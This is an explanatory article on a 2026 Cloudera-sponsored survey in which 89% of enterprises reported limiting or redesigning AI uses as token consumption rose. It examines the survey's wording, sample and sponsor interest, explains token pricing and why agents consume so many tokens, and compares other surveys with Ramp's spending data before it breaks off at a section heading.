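# The 2026 survey finding that 89% of enterprises cut back or redesigned AI over token costs: how to judge it, and how AI spending is tracked and controlled

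## What the survey found and how companies pay for AI

*The State of Enterprise AI 2026: The New Rules of Scale* is a survey report on how organisations run artificial intelligence and what they get for the money. Cloudera, which sells software for storing and analysing business data and for running AI on it, published the report in late October 2026. In its most quoted result, 89% of respondents said that their organisation had limited or redesigned some of its uses of AI as it consumed more tokens. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that AI models read and write, and vendors bill for AI use by the number of tokens.

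Cloudera commissioned the survey from Wakefield Research, a polling firm. Wakefield questioned 1,500 IT leaders and decision-makers worldwide in September 2026, including 525 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA), according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site. Coverage had begun by 27 October, when The Datatech Times published *Cloudera survey* (2026). A Chinese trade article of 4 November, CBINEWS's *AI规模化困局* (2026), seems to follow Cloudera's announcement closely and words the main result most carefully. It reports that respondents' organisations had limited or redesigned some AI "use cases" as token consumption grew. A use case here means much the same as a deployment, an AI system that an organisation uses regularly for a particular job. The headline of ITPro's *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (2026) uses the stronger phrase "scaled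 back".

The table gives the main worldwide results. The first two rows follow CBINEWS's wording, and the rest comes from ITPro. In the second row, a workload is the computing that a deployment requires, wherever it runs.

| What respondents reported about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| Limited or redesigned some AI uses as token consumption rose | 89% |
| Moved AI workloads in response to higher or more volatile costs | 45% |
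| Met higher AI costs than expected | 41% |
| Increased its investment in AI | 55% |
| Gets more value from AI than it costs | 23% |
| Gets value roughly equal to the cost | 58% |
| Sees little or no measurable impact from AI | 27% |
| Can measure end-to-end AI costs at least somewhat accurately | 90% |
| Can measure those costs very accurately | 27% |

The last row is a subset of the row above it, so 63% of respondents rated themselves only "somewhat" accurate. The two answers on value add up to 81%. The other 19% are presumably a mix of people who think AI costs more than it brings in and people who could not tell.

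Results vary little by region. ITWeb reported that 85% of EMEA respondents had limited or redesigned AI uses. In the Asia-Pacific region the share was 89%, the same as worldwide. EMEA respondents also judged value much as everyone else did, with 23% seeing returns above costs and 57% saying they were breaking even. More direct evidence of cutbacks comes from IT-Online, another South African site, which reported that 47% of EMEA respondents had moved AI workloads because of unpredictable costs for storage and inference (the running of a trained model), and 25% had paused or cancelled projects outright.

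Wakefield also asked about problems other than cost. Worldwide, 75% of respondents said that governance and compliance held back their wider use of AI, and 55% said that spending on them had grown faster than expected. Governance work is fairly routine. Warren Olivier, Cloudera's regional vice-president for Africa, told ITWeb that for each new use, someone has to approve the data sources, who may read the results and how to handle mistakes. In EMEA, 75% of respondents named governance as a barrier, compared with 45% who named token and inference costs. Worldwide, 98% of respondents said that their organisation had scaled back or withdrawn a deployment after the AI failed, made things up or behaved unexpectedly.

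This survey is easy to confuse with an earlier one, *The Great AI Re-Architecture*, whose results Cloudera (2026) announced on 11 August. Wakefield conducted both surveys, each with 1,500 respondents, but it ran the earlier one in June, among enterprise architects, data architects and heads of cloud infrastructure in nine countries. Two of the June results resemble the ones above. 84% of respondents reported higher infrastructure costs because of AI, and 66% had moved AI workloads from public clouds back to private clouds or their own data centres within the past year. News reports may already have mixed up at least one figure from the two surveys. IT-Online reports that 47% of EMEA organisations in the September survey moved workloads over costs, while ITWeb attributes a 47% figure for the same thing to the June survey, in a sentence about South Africa.

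### Tokens and the rates for them

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens. A short, common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word may be several. Ordinary English has roughly four tokens for every three words, so a 3,000-word contract is about 4,000 tokens.

Vendors quote prices per million tokens, and most set three rates, including one for input and one for output. Input tokens are everything the model is given to read: the user's question, any accompanying documents, and the standing instructions that a company's software adds to each request. Output tokens are what the model produces. They usually cost several times as much because a model can process a long input largely in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time, with a further pass through the network for each. Many current models also work through a problem in writing before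 they answer, and vendors generally charge for that text as output, even though users may never see it.

Cached input is the cheapest. When a request opens with text that the model has just processed, such as the same long instructions or the same contract, the vendor can reuse the stored results of that work and charge a fraction of the normal input rate. The bill for any stretch of use is then a simple sum:

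cost = (new input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

This example uses invented but plausible rates of $2 per million tokens for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. An employee who submits a 5,000-token document and gets back a 500-token summary spends one cent on input and half a cent on output. A request that costs 1.5 cents is too cheap on its own to make a company redesign its use of AI.

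### Why agents use so many tokens

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many rounds. In each round it calls a tool, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code, and uses the result to select the next step. Companies use agents to write and test software, for instance, or to resolve a customer's complaint from start to finish.

The cost comes from sending the same text repeatedly. A model has no memory of its own between calls, so the software that runs the agent typically resends the whole record of the task every round, and the record keeps growing.

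Suppose an agent starts from the same 5,000-token document and works for ten rounds. Each round adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 from the model and 1,500 from its tools. The model rereads the whole record each round, so its input grows from 5,000 tokens in the first round to 23,000 in the tenth. That adds up to 140,000 input tokens, though the finished record is 25,000 tokens long. At the rates above and without caching, the task costs 33 cents, or 22 times as much as the single summary. If caching works perfectly, 117,000 of the input tokens are repeats billed at the lower cached rate, and the cost falls to about 12 cents. An agent that needs twenty rounds reads 480,000 tokens, more than three times as many, because input grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

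The number of model calls behind a single agent decision varies widely, from five to twenty according to a solutions engineering director at Cloudera in TechRadar's opinion piece *AI's trillion dollar token reckoning*. The director gives the example of a bank that uses AI to choose what to offer each customer next, and the piece compares a price of £0.50 per million input tokens with one of £3. The difference is too small to notice in a demonstration. But if the bank handles 100 million customer events, with ten calls per event and 2,000 input tokens per call (all assumed figures), the input tokens would cost £1 million with the cheaper model and £6 million with the more expensive one.

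### Fees per user and usage-based pricing

This arithmetic doesn't affect customers who pay a flat fee. Vendors have long sold much business software at a fixed price per user, often called a seat, and they sold many AI tools the same way. A company that buys 1,000 seats at $30 a month owes $30,000 a month however much its staff use the tool. The finance department can work out the year's cost from the headcount, and the vendor bears any extra cost from heavy use.

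Usage-based pricing, which charges for the amount consumed, moves that risk to the customer. The bill now depends on how many people use the tool, which models they pick, how much text they attach and how long their agents run, and no one in the company controls all of these. The number of employees becomes a poor guide to the bill because use varies so much from person to person. ITPro reported that researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use around $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI is an extreme case, since its staff build AI for a living, but under a flat fee, even a more than tenfold gap between colleagues doesn't show up in the bill. Many contracts now combine the two methods, charging a fee per user that includes a token allowance and then charging for each token beyond it.

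A Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times in May 2026 describes earlier flat-fee, unlimited-use AI subscriptions as a subsidy from the model-makers, which often lost money on their heaviest users. Agents made such users more common, since one person can start one or more agents and leave them running. The model-makers also had to match demand to the computing capacity they could supply. They shifted towards usage-based pricing, so customers had to look at their own consumption, many for the first time.

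Many executives expect the change to last and to spread to other software. In an EY (2026) poll of senior US leaders, 82% of those whose organisations were investing in AI expected per-seat pricing to become less relevant in their industry over the next five years.

### Why the complaints came in 2026

Early in 2026, executives in many industries urged employees to use AI in their work and to spend freely on experiments, partly, according to the Wall Street Journal, to show investors that their companies would not fall behind. Some companies put up leaderboards of who used AI most, ITPro reported, and others treated use as a measure of productivity. Employees responded by using as many tokens as possible to look keen, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing. They kept doing this after vendors switched from flat fees to charging by the token, which drove up their employers' bills.

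Matan Grinberg, who heads the coding-automation company Factory, relayed an executive's account of AI use at a large financial institution. Employees were spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on tokens, and some were sending very simple questions or small talk to the most expensive models. Grinberg compared this to hiring Albert Einstein to help a child with algebra, when "you can probably find someone cheaper".

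Some companies used up their annual AI budget in three months, and others saw their bills double or triple. The best-known case is Uber, though accounts differ. The Wall Street Journal quotes an Uber executive as saying that the company had used up its annual budget for agents by March. ITPro and TechRadar both say that Uber spent its whole AI budget in four months, and TechRadar attributes the spending to about 5,000 engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Uber later capped what its staff could spend.

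Other large employers changed their message at about the same time. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote to employees in April that nobody should use AI tools for the sake of it and that token use alone did not measure impact. Accenture, the consulting firm, told staff to stop using AI for basic jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. Microsoft withdrew Claude Code from some employees who could use an in-house assistant instead, but its spokesman said the company wanted to standardise its tools and that cost was not the reason.

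ITPro attributes these episodes to tokenmaxxing more than to the general cost of AI. That is probably right for the companies that ranked or rewarded use, but it does not explain the overall growth in consumption. Google said in the spring that it was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, seven times as many as a year earlier. Much of that growth would have happened without leaderboards, as agents took on longer tasks.

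Prices also fell sharply during the year. The LLM Token Expenditure Index, cited by ITPro, dropped from over $2 per million tokens in June to $0.95 on 25 October. If the index averages what buyers actually pay, as its name suggests, part of the drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from cuts in list prices. Wakefield ran its survey in September, partway through this decline, and its respondents had spent the first half of the year paying the higher prices.

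## Judging the 89% figure from its question, sample and sponsor

ITPro, ITWeb, IT-Online and CBINEWS all paraphrase the question behind the 89% figure, but none prints its exact wording or the answer options. Their paraphrases differ on what organisations did and why.

| Where the wording appears | What organisations did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| CBINEWS, article | Limited some AI uses or redesigned them | As token consumption rose |
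| CBINEWS, headline | Had to redesign AI uses | Rising costs |
| ITWeb and IT-Online, on EMEA | Limited or redesigned AI uses | Because of rising token consumption |
| The Datatech Times, headline | Redesigned AI uses | Costs |
| ITPro, headline | Scaled back AI deployments | Token costs |
| ITPro, first sentence | Scaled back AI plans or had to redesign them | Token costs this year |

CBINEWS's article and the two South African sites agree that the answer covered limiting or redesigning AI, and that consumption had risen. Their versions are probably the closest to what Wakefield asked, but they differ on cause. "Because of" means that rising consumption led to the change. "As consumption rose" means only that the two happened in the same period, so an IT leader could truthfully agree to it after a redesign that had several motives.

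### One redesigned use is enough

Limiting an AI use means people get less of it, for example because a company gives fewer employees access or stops an agent after a set number of rounds. Redesigning means doing the same job in another way, and the amount of work may grow. The agent described earlier, which works through a document in ten rounds, costs 33 cents a task without caching and about 12 cents with it. A company that switches caching on has redesigned that deployment, and its IT director could answer yes to the survey question. If employees then run the agent three times as often, the company uses three times as many tokens and spends about 36 cents for every 33 it spent before.

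ITPro's headline left out "redesign", which made the result appear to be only about companies using less AI. The article's first sentence includes redesign, but many people will have seen only the headline. The Datatech Times kept "redesigned" and left out "limited", which is just as incomplete but much less alarming. None of the coverage gives separate figures for limiting and redesigning, so companies that only redesigned something could be a small part of the 89% or nearly all of it.

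Replacing "consumption" with "costs" also changes the meaning. The survey answer concerns the number of tokens used, which can rise while prices fall. Prices did fall in the months around the survey, according to the index that ITPro quotes. A yes answer does not show that tokens became more expensive or that the company ended up spending less.

Then there is the word "some". A company that reworked one deployment out of fifty counts the same as a company that shut down half of them. This favours a high result wherever companies run many deployments. Suppose that each deployment has a one-in-ten chance of being limited or redesigned in a given period, independently of the others. The chance that a company with n deployments has changed at least one is

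1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each AI deployment had an independent 10% chance of being cut back or redesigned, a company with five deployments would have a 41% chance of changing at least one, and a company with 21 would have an 89% chance. Real deployments are not independent, since one budget decision can affect many at once, but the example shows that about nine in ten companies could answer yes even if nine in ten deployments were unchanged.

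When pollsters publish a stricter answer next to a loose one, the stricter share is much lower. In SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), 89% of respondents had experienced "some level" of overspending on AI agents, and 64% called it moderate or significant. In Cloudera's June survey (2026), 95% had delayed or cancelled AI projects over governance, compliance or regulation, and 55% had done so with more than six. In the September survey, the answers on measuring AI costs drop from 90% to 27%. The coverage gives no stricter figure for limiting and redesigning AI. The September survey's 89% may be a sum of several answers, such as "a few uses" and "many uses", in which case Cloudera could publish the share for each.

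### How the result fits with rising investment

In the survey, 89% of respondents reported limiting or redesigning AI uses, and 55% reported increased investment in AI. If Wakefield put both questions to everyone, at least 44% of respondents must have reported both, because the two figures add up to 144%. That is at least about half of those who had limited or redesigned something. This overlap is the best evidence within the survey against reading the 89% as a general retreat from AI. A company can rework an expensive deployment because it intends to use it more.

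In the survey, 41% of respondents reported higher costs than expected. Even if all of them were among the 89% who limited or redesigned an AI use, the other 48% did so without reporting a cost surprise. Some may have forecast the growth and planned for it, and others may have acted before their bills rose too far. Wakefield may also have offered higher costs as one item in a list of problems, and respondents may have ticked only the most serious ones. In any case, "forced to redesign" describes these organisations' experience poorly.

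The best evidence of AI work that stopped is the 25% of EMEA respondents (about 131 of 525) whose organisations had paused or cancelled projects. Since 85% in the region had limited or redesigned something, at least 60% did so without pausing or cancelling anything. Even the 25% may overstate how much work stopped permanently, because paused projects can restart. IT-Online mentions these cancellations in the same sentence as rising inference and storage costs, but doesn't make clear whether costs were the reason for all of them.

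In EMEA, 75% of IT leaders named governance as a barrier and 45% named token and inference costs. These figures add up to 120%, so respondents must have been free to name more than one barrier, and at least 20% named both. ITWeb's description of governance as the most frequently cited barrier is therefore safer than IT-Online's, which calls it the "primary" barrier for 75%. The EMEA figures also mean that at least 40% of respondents there had limited or redesigned AI uses as token consumption rose, yet did not count token costs among their barriers.

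This makes sense because governance mostly holds up deployments that have not started, while token costs tend to arise once a deployment is busy. An insurer might have one agent that handles car claims, already reworked to use fewer tokens, and another for reading medical records that is still waiting for approval. It would name governance as a barrier and could fairly leave out token costs. Approval can take a long time because companies often handle it by hand for each project and may have to repeat it for every cloud or data centre a workload uses, ITWeb reports. The pattern is much the same in the Asia-Pacific region, with 73% naming governance as a constraint and 89% limiting or redesigning AI uses.

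Some redesigns may have had little to do with tokens. Worldwide, 84% of respondents said that rules on where data must stay, or which country's law applies to it, influence where they run AI, and 58% said that moving a workload takes a moderate or substantial redesign. A company that redesigned its AI while moving it to satisfy a regulator could therefore be counted in the 89% if its token consumption was also growing, as it was at most companies in 2026.

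### What the margin of error leaves out

Pollsters often give a margin of error, which measures how far a result is likely to stray from the true figure through the luck of the draw. For a share p among n people chosen at random, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the sample were random, the 95% margin of error for the 89% figure among 1,500 respondents would be 1.6 percentage points, putting the true figure between about 87% and 91%. For the 85% figure among 525 respondents in EMEA, the margin would be 3.1 points, or about 82% to 88%. If Wakefield gave every answer equal weight, the figures imply that about 91% of the 975 respondents outside EMEA had limited or redesigned something. Chance alone would seldom produce that six-point gap between EMEA and the rest in random samples of these sizes.

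But the formula only works for random samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, and nobody has a complete list of the world's IT leaders from which to draw one. Accounts of the September survey give the month, the number of respondents and their general role, but little about how Wakefield found them. According to the fuller method note for the June survey, Wakefield emailed invitations to an online survey and questioned 600 people in the United States, 200 in Britain and 100 in each of seven other countries. They worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees, or at least 250 in Spain, Singapore and South Africa. The September survey probably used a similar method, but its mix of countries or its quotas must have changed, because the June survey had only 400 respondents in EMEA.

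People choose whether to answer an emailed survey, and one about AI may appeal most to those with something to report. If IT leaders whose organisations had limited or redesigned AI uses were twice as likely to respond as other IT leaders, a true share of 80% would appear as 89%. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be 73%. A larger sample would have the same bias, only with a smaller margin of error. The bias could also run the other way if the people with the highest token bills were too busy to take part.

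By the same calculation, if the true share were only half, affected leaders would have had to respond about eight times as readily as the others to produce the 89% figure, which is hard to believe. So uneven response alone probably didn't turn a minority into a majority, at least among the kind of people Wakefield invited. It could easily have raised a true share of three-quarters to nine-tenths.

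The bigger unknown is who those people were. In June, 77% of respondents' organisations were actively using AI. In September, 98% had scaled back or withdrawn an AI deployment, so they must have had one. Adoption probably didn't grow that much over the summer. Wakefield may have accepted only organisations that already used AI, or it may have asked about use more loosely. If it excluded non-users, the 89% covers only organisations using AI, and the share of all organisations is lower.

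Company size matters for a similar reason. A minimum of 1,000 employees, as in most of the June survey, would exclude the great majority of the world's businesses. Large companies also tend to have more AI deployments, which gives them more chances to have changed one, as the calculation with 21 deployments shows. The 89% may therefore be a poor benchmark for a firm with a single chatbot.

Weighting, which counts some answers more heavily so that a sample better matches the population, could correct part of this. The June method note mentions none. Without weighting, 40% of that survey's worldwide result came from the United States, and Singapore counted for as much as India. For *The Data Readiness Index*, which Cloudera (2026) announced in April, a different pollster, Researchscape, weighted the answers of 1,270 IT leaders by their countries' economic output. That makes the balance between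 countries more sensible, but it can't show whether the people who answered in each country resemble those who didn't.

The claim that 89% of enterprises cut back or redesigned AI rests on one person's account of each organisation. An IT leader at a large bank will know about the systems the IT department runs but may know little about an agent the marketing team bought on its own. The result could be too low if leaders missed changes elsewhere in the company, or too high if they mistook a planned redesign for a finished one. Few of them could measure AI costs very accurately, so many must have been estimating when they linked a change to token consumption.

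### Cloudera's interest in the result

Cloudera's software runs in customers' own data centres as well as in public clouds, and the company sells that choice as a remedy for unpredictable AI bills. It has advertised its on-premises service for running models as a way of "avoiding the volatile costs of the cloud", and the September survey included volatile costs in its questions as one of the reasons for moving workloads. Cloudera had revenue of $1.2 billion in its latest financial year, according to El Español's *De Hadoop a la IA agéntica* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Sansbury, has consistently argued that private data centres will remain important, and did so again at Cloudera's New York conference in the week the survey appeared.

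Other Cloudera executives were making the same argument. At the conference, product director Wim Stoop said of public AI providers that "the more you use your model, the more you get hit on cost", and called this probably the biggest challenge organisations now face (Stevens, 2026, *Enterprise AI strategy sees Cloudera bringing models to the data*). In February, Abhas Ricky, Cloudera's chief strategy officer, had argued in Fortune (2026) that the largest models are too powerful, slow and expensive for many applications, which leads to "stalled rollouts and constrained use cases". Cloudera was therefore describing this problem in public seven months before it paid for a survey that asked about it.

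The announcement, as CBINEWS carries it, presents the findings and then recommends Cloudera's platform, which lets customers change where they run AI without moving their data. The executives' comments on the findings are also company copy. ITPro and CBINEWS quote Brian Martin, a chief technology officer at Cloudera, as saying that costs change, models evolve and the right place to run a workload changes with them. ITWeb and IT-Online attribute the same words to Francisco Mateo-Sidron, Cloudera's head of the EMEA region.

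None of this means that anyone invented an answer. A sponsor has more influence over which problems a pollster asks about, how low the bar for a yes is, and which results go at the top of the press release. Cloudera's other surveys suggest that it likes results close to 100% or close to zero:

- Cloudera (2025) announced that 96% of IT leaders had AI "at least somewhat" integrated into their core business processes. It called this an increase from 88% a year earlier, although the earlier question had asked whether companies were using AI at all.
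- Cloudera's *Only 7% of Enterprises Say Their Data Is Completely Ready for AI* (2026) reports on a survey of just over 230 members of the Harvard Business Review's audience. A further 27% said that their data was not very ready or not at all ready, which leaves about two-thirds somewhere in between and out of the headline.
- In the survey behind *The Data Readiness Index*, every respondent was at least "somewhat" willing to adapt existing frameworks to make data ready for AI.
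- The 66% in Cloudera's *The Great AI Re-Architecture* who had moved AI workloads out of public clouds had moved "at least some" of them.

Counting answers of "at least somewhat" produces very high figures, while counting only "completely" produces very low ones. Both can be accurate, but neither shows the large group in the middle, where most organisations probably are. The respondents behind June's 95% figure blamed governance, compliance and regulation for their delayed and cancelled projects, but Cloudera uses the result in its announcement to argue that companies need a new data architecture, which it sells. Poor architecture can make governance harder, but the figure doesn't show that it did here.

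The form of the question also affects how important cost looks. When Researchscape asked early in 2026 why AI projects fall short, 16% of respondents named cost overruns, behind data quality at 22%. The low percentages suggest each person gave one main reason. Token bills rose sharply after that survey, so the problem may well have grown by September. But even in the same week, asking for the main reason for failure would give very different results from asking about any change to any deployment.

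Cloudera's interest is no reason to discard the answers, and companies with other interests also sponsor research. CoreWeave, which rents out cloud computing for AI, paid for CoreWeave and Humatica's *Humatica Study Finds Two in Three Enterprises Now Depend on AI*. In that study, cost came last of four reasons for moving a critical workload onto infrastructure that a company controls. Cloudera also published results that are awkward for a seller of AI software, such as the 27% who see little or no measurable impact. A year earlier, 1% had yet to see results, though that question was probably worded differently. Cost was also not the dominant reason for running AI in several places in the September results. Worldwide, 38% of respondents named cost reduction, 38% named data rules and 42% named resilience.

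The most extreme figure in the September survey is the 98% who had scaled back or withdrawn a deployment after errors. Like the 89%, it combines a mild response with a severe one, but ITWeb reported only the severe one, saying that 98% had "withdrawn" a deployment. Cloudera's Warren Olivier reads the figure partly as a sign of better monitoring. "You can only pull back on a deployment you're watching," Olivier told ITWeb, adding that a team that sees a model go wrong and switches it off has done its job. Olivier still found it worrying that the figure was so close to 100%, because production systems face messy records and unexpected uses that a pilot project never tests.

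Olivier's reading is plausible, although Cloudera also sells monitoring and so has a commercial interest in it. ITWeb also describes a small South African survey by DayOne, a network for technology professionals, in which organisations with mature AI operations were more likely to have abandoned an AI project than less experienced ones. The same reasoning applies to the 89%, because a company that redesigns a deployment over rising token use must have noticed the rise. A company that has changed nothing may already be efficient or may not be looking at its bill.

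At most, the survey shows that 89% of the 1,500 IT leaders Wakefield questioned for Cloudera in September 2026 said their organisation had limited or redesigned some of its AI uses as token consumption rose. Of that 89%, about half or more also reported increased investment in AI.

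## Comparing the figure with other surveys and with spending records

Of the many other surveys about AI costs in 2026, five are useful to compare with Cloudera's. Like Cloudera, their sponsors have something to sell. EY, Capgemini and McKinsey are consulting firms, IDC sells market research, and Mavvrik sells software for tracking AI costs. Capgemini's results come from CNA's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. The rest come from the sponsors' own publications, which are EY's July press release, Mavvrik's *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026), McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence* and IDC's *Tokenmaxxing Is Dead. The Governance Gap Isn’t* (2026).

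The table sorts the results by what respondents reported, because a company worried about costs may not have overspent, and one that overspent may not have cut anything.

| What respondents reported | Sponsor | Sample and date (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about token use and its costs | EY | 534 senior US leaders, 24 April to 17 May | 82% |
| Worry about AI costs | Capgemini | 500 executives in 10 countries, at companies with revenue above $1 billion, published in November | 53% |
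| Spending above expectations or budget | Capgemini | As above | 59%, by 24% on average |
| Spending above the AI budget | McKinsey | Companies in many industries, published in July | 93% |
| Spending above the 2025 budget for AI in the cloud | IDC | Organisations in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa, April | 61%; 83% of the overruns were under 15% |
| Reconsidering their approach because of token costs | EY | Those in the sample above whose organisations use token-billed tools | 98% |
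| Considering a larger or smaller rollout | EY | As above | 37% larger, 15% smaller |
| A business decision changed by an unexpected AI cost | Mavvrik | 396 enterprises, April and May | 62% |
| An AI initiative delayed or cancelled over cost | Mavvrik | As above | 25% |

### Overspending is not cutting back

A company can report concern without acting on it, and the share that do so depends heavily on how the pollster asks. Capgemini's figure rose from 45% to 53% in a year, a modest increase given that some companies used up their annual AI budget within months that year.

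The overspending figures are evidence of growing use, but they hide large differences in the size of the overruns. McKinsey's 93% counts a company that went 2% over budget the same as one that spent double its budget. IDC's more informative figures show that about 51% of all its respondents went over by less than 15%, and only about 10% by more. Capgemini's overruns were larger, possibly because IDC asked about 2025 budgets and Capgemini about the past year, which included the high bills of early 2026. IDC takes the small overruns as evidence that early controls work, but it would need to compare companies with and without controls to show that.

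EY found that AI spending had fallen short of earlier expectations. A year before its spring poll, 35% of leaders at organisations investing in AI expected to be spending $10 million or more by the time of the poll, but only 23% were. Many companies could still have gone over budget. Suppose a company predicted in spring 2025 that it would soon spend $10 million a year on AI, then budgeted $6 million and spent $7 million. It would be 17% over budget but $3 million below its earlier forecast.

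### Why so few companies report actual reductions

EY's 98% is the closest match to Cloudera's 89%, because it also includes opposite responses. Among leaders whose organisations use token-billed tools, 15% were considering a smaller rollout and more than twice as many were considering a larger one. Similarly, 15% were slowing adoption and 29% were speeding it up. Between 15% and 30% of the group therefore leaned towards less AI or slower adoption, depending on how much the two groups of 15% overlap. Some respondents were probably describing their general plans, since cost is an odd reason to expand. Even so, it would be wrong to report EY's 98% as a retreat from AI.

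Mavvrik asked about a more drastic step, delaying or cancelling AI initiatives, and far fewer companies reported it. Its 25% figure is uncertain because two trade publications give different bases for it. CIO Dive (2026) reports it as a quarter of all respondents. CFO Dive (2026) reports it as a quarter of the 62% for whom an unexpected cost had changed a decision, which would be about 15% of the whole sample. Mavvrik's release seems closer to CIO Dive's version, but its headline says that one in four companies "cancelled a program", without mentioning that the figure includes companies that only delayed one.

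Mavvrik's respondents most often traced surprise costs to their data platforms, the systems that store and process company data. CFO Dive reports that 43% named token costs as a top source. So the share of companies that cancelled something specifically because of token costs must be smaller than the share that delayed or cancelled something over any AI cost.

The gap between these figures and 89% makes sense because companies can cut costs without cancelling a deployment. Cancelling a useful deployment loses all its benefits, so companies will usually first try switching to a cheaper model, shortening the instructions or limiting an agent's rounds, which may save a good part of the cost and keep most of the benefit. About a third of the organisations McKinsey surveyed had already saved 20% to 30% by actively reducing waste. Those that did so by reworking a deployment could answer yes to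 Cloudera's question without having stopped anything.

EY and Mavvrik ran their surveys in the spring, so they would have missed any projects cancelled as bills arrived over the summer. The best later figure doesn't suggest a surge in cancellations. In Cloudera's September survey, 25% of respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had paused or cancelled projects, the same as the higher reading of Mavvrik's result. SnapLogic's survey found that 54% of enterprises had abandoned agent projects, a much higher share, but its headline doesn't link those decisions to token costs.

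A majority in McKinsey's survey also expected their AI spending to rise by at least 25% over the next 12 months. The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that most still planned to increase spending, even though AI had saved them much less than they had projected, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 44% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier.

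### What Ramp's customers spend

Surveys depend on what one person in each company knows and remembers. Records of payments avoid that problem, and they can help to separate a fall in use from a fall in price:

spending on tokens = tokens bought × average price paid

Spending growth can slow because companies use less AI or because they pay less for the same use. Distinguishing the two requires token counts as well as spending totals, since the number of tokens should fall in the first case but hold steady in the second, while the average price falls.

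Ramp, a US company, provides corporate cards and expense software to more than 70,000 organisations. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, publishes a monthly index of what they spend on AI. In July, when Ramp (2026) launched a product for controlling token spending, it reported that its customers' spending on tokens had risen 20.7-fold since June 2025.

Growth in token spending then nearly stopped. Token spending rose 42% in July but only 1.5% across August and September, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. AI spending in October was 1.65% above September's, Kharazian wrote in Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The choice of dates matters, because token spending rose 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October, though that is still far below July's pace.

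Token use kept rising throughout. Ramp's average price per million tokens fell 21% in about a month that autumn. If that fall and the 1.65% rise in spending covered the same month and the same purchases, customers bought about 29% more tokens (1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.29). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports an average price of $0.68 in early September, down 41% from its March peak of $1.15. At that price, customers had to buy 69% more tokens than in March to spend the same amount.

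Kharazian at first allowed that engineers' holidays might partly explain August's weak spending. By October, in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian had ruled this out because token volumes rose over the same period. The reasoning is sound, since engineers on holiday should use fewer tokens as well as spend less, but volumes might have risen even faster without the holidays. However, the slowdown lasted into the autumn, which counts against a purely seasonal explanation.

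The most alarming figure from August was Ramp's initial report that the heaviest-spending 1% of companies had cut their median monthly AI spending by 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. Ramp revises these estimates a lot. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* first put the July figure at about $7,400. That figure rose to $7,976 a month later and $9,873 a month after that, partly because late transactions came in and Ramp added more AI vendors. By October the top 1% were spending $10,200, above even the revised July figure.

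Ordinary companies spend far less, but their spending was also rising. Ramp's median customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, up 93 cents in a month and up from a published figure of $11.95 in July. Some of the increase since July may come from revisions to the data, but there is no sign that the typical customer cut back.

### Why the average price fell

The average price falls both when vendors cut prices and when customers switch to cheaper models, but only switching changes how companies use AI. A company that pays less only because its vendor cut prices has not redesigned its use of AI.

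In September 2026, Ramp heard from businesses that had made cheaper standard models the default for all staff. The share of tokens going to frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, had fallen to 45% from a peak of 53% in August. One in three businesses using Ramp's token-tracking product had found work they could move to a cheaper model. Price also limited demand for the most expensive models. Ramp found that Anthropic's Fable 5, at roughly $10 per million tokens, made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month.

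Price cuts were probably the larger cause, at least by the autumn. UA.News reported that in September OpenAI halved what developers pay for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic made large cuts to the prices of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. In October the frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5%, which suggests that companies were not rushing to cheaper models. Kharazian made the same argument in December in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*. He said spending growth had slowed while token use kept growing, mostly because competition between the big model companies had pushed prices down. Companies were still buying the top models, which had become much cheaper.

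Agents can also lower the average price per token while making each task more expensive. In the earlier example with invented rates, the single summary costs about $2.73 per million tokens and the ten-round agent with perfect caching costs $0.82, because most of the agent's tokens are repeats billed at the lower cached rate. If a company replaced summaries with such agents, its average price would fall by 70% even if vendors' rates and its choice of model stayed the same, but each task would cost eight times as much.

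This also makes token counts an imperfect measure of use, because an agent that rereads its record twenty times has not done twenty times the work. Ramp's figures are strong evidence that companies were running more AI, but they don't measure how many more tasks it completed.

The same combination appears on a larger scale at OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers can reach hundreds of models. OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026. The average price fell from $0.77 to $0.14 per million tokens. Multiplying volume by price shows that weekly spending rose about 60-fold, from about $385,000 to $23 million. Part of this growth came from OpenRouter winning customers, and a marketplace that makes it easy to switch models will attract people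 looking for lower prices. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 26% of the spending. Among Ramp's customers, by contrast, open-weight models remained marginal.

Silicon Data's index of spending on language models, which had begun to fall by June, adds to the doubt about what an average price means. According to Fortune (2026), Citadel Securities attributed the fall to a split between frontier AI, which a few technology-heavy firms could afford, and the "everyday" AI that the rest of the economy used. An average across both groups can fall because everyday use grows faster, even if the heaviest users pay the same.

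### Who is missing from Ramp's data

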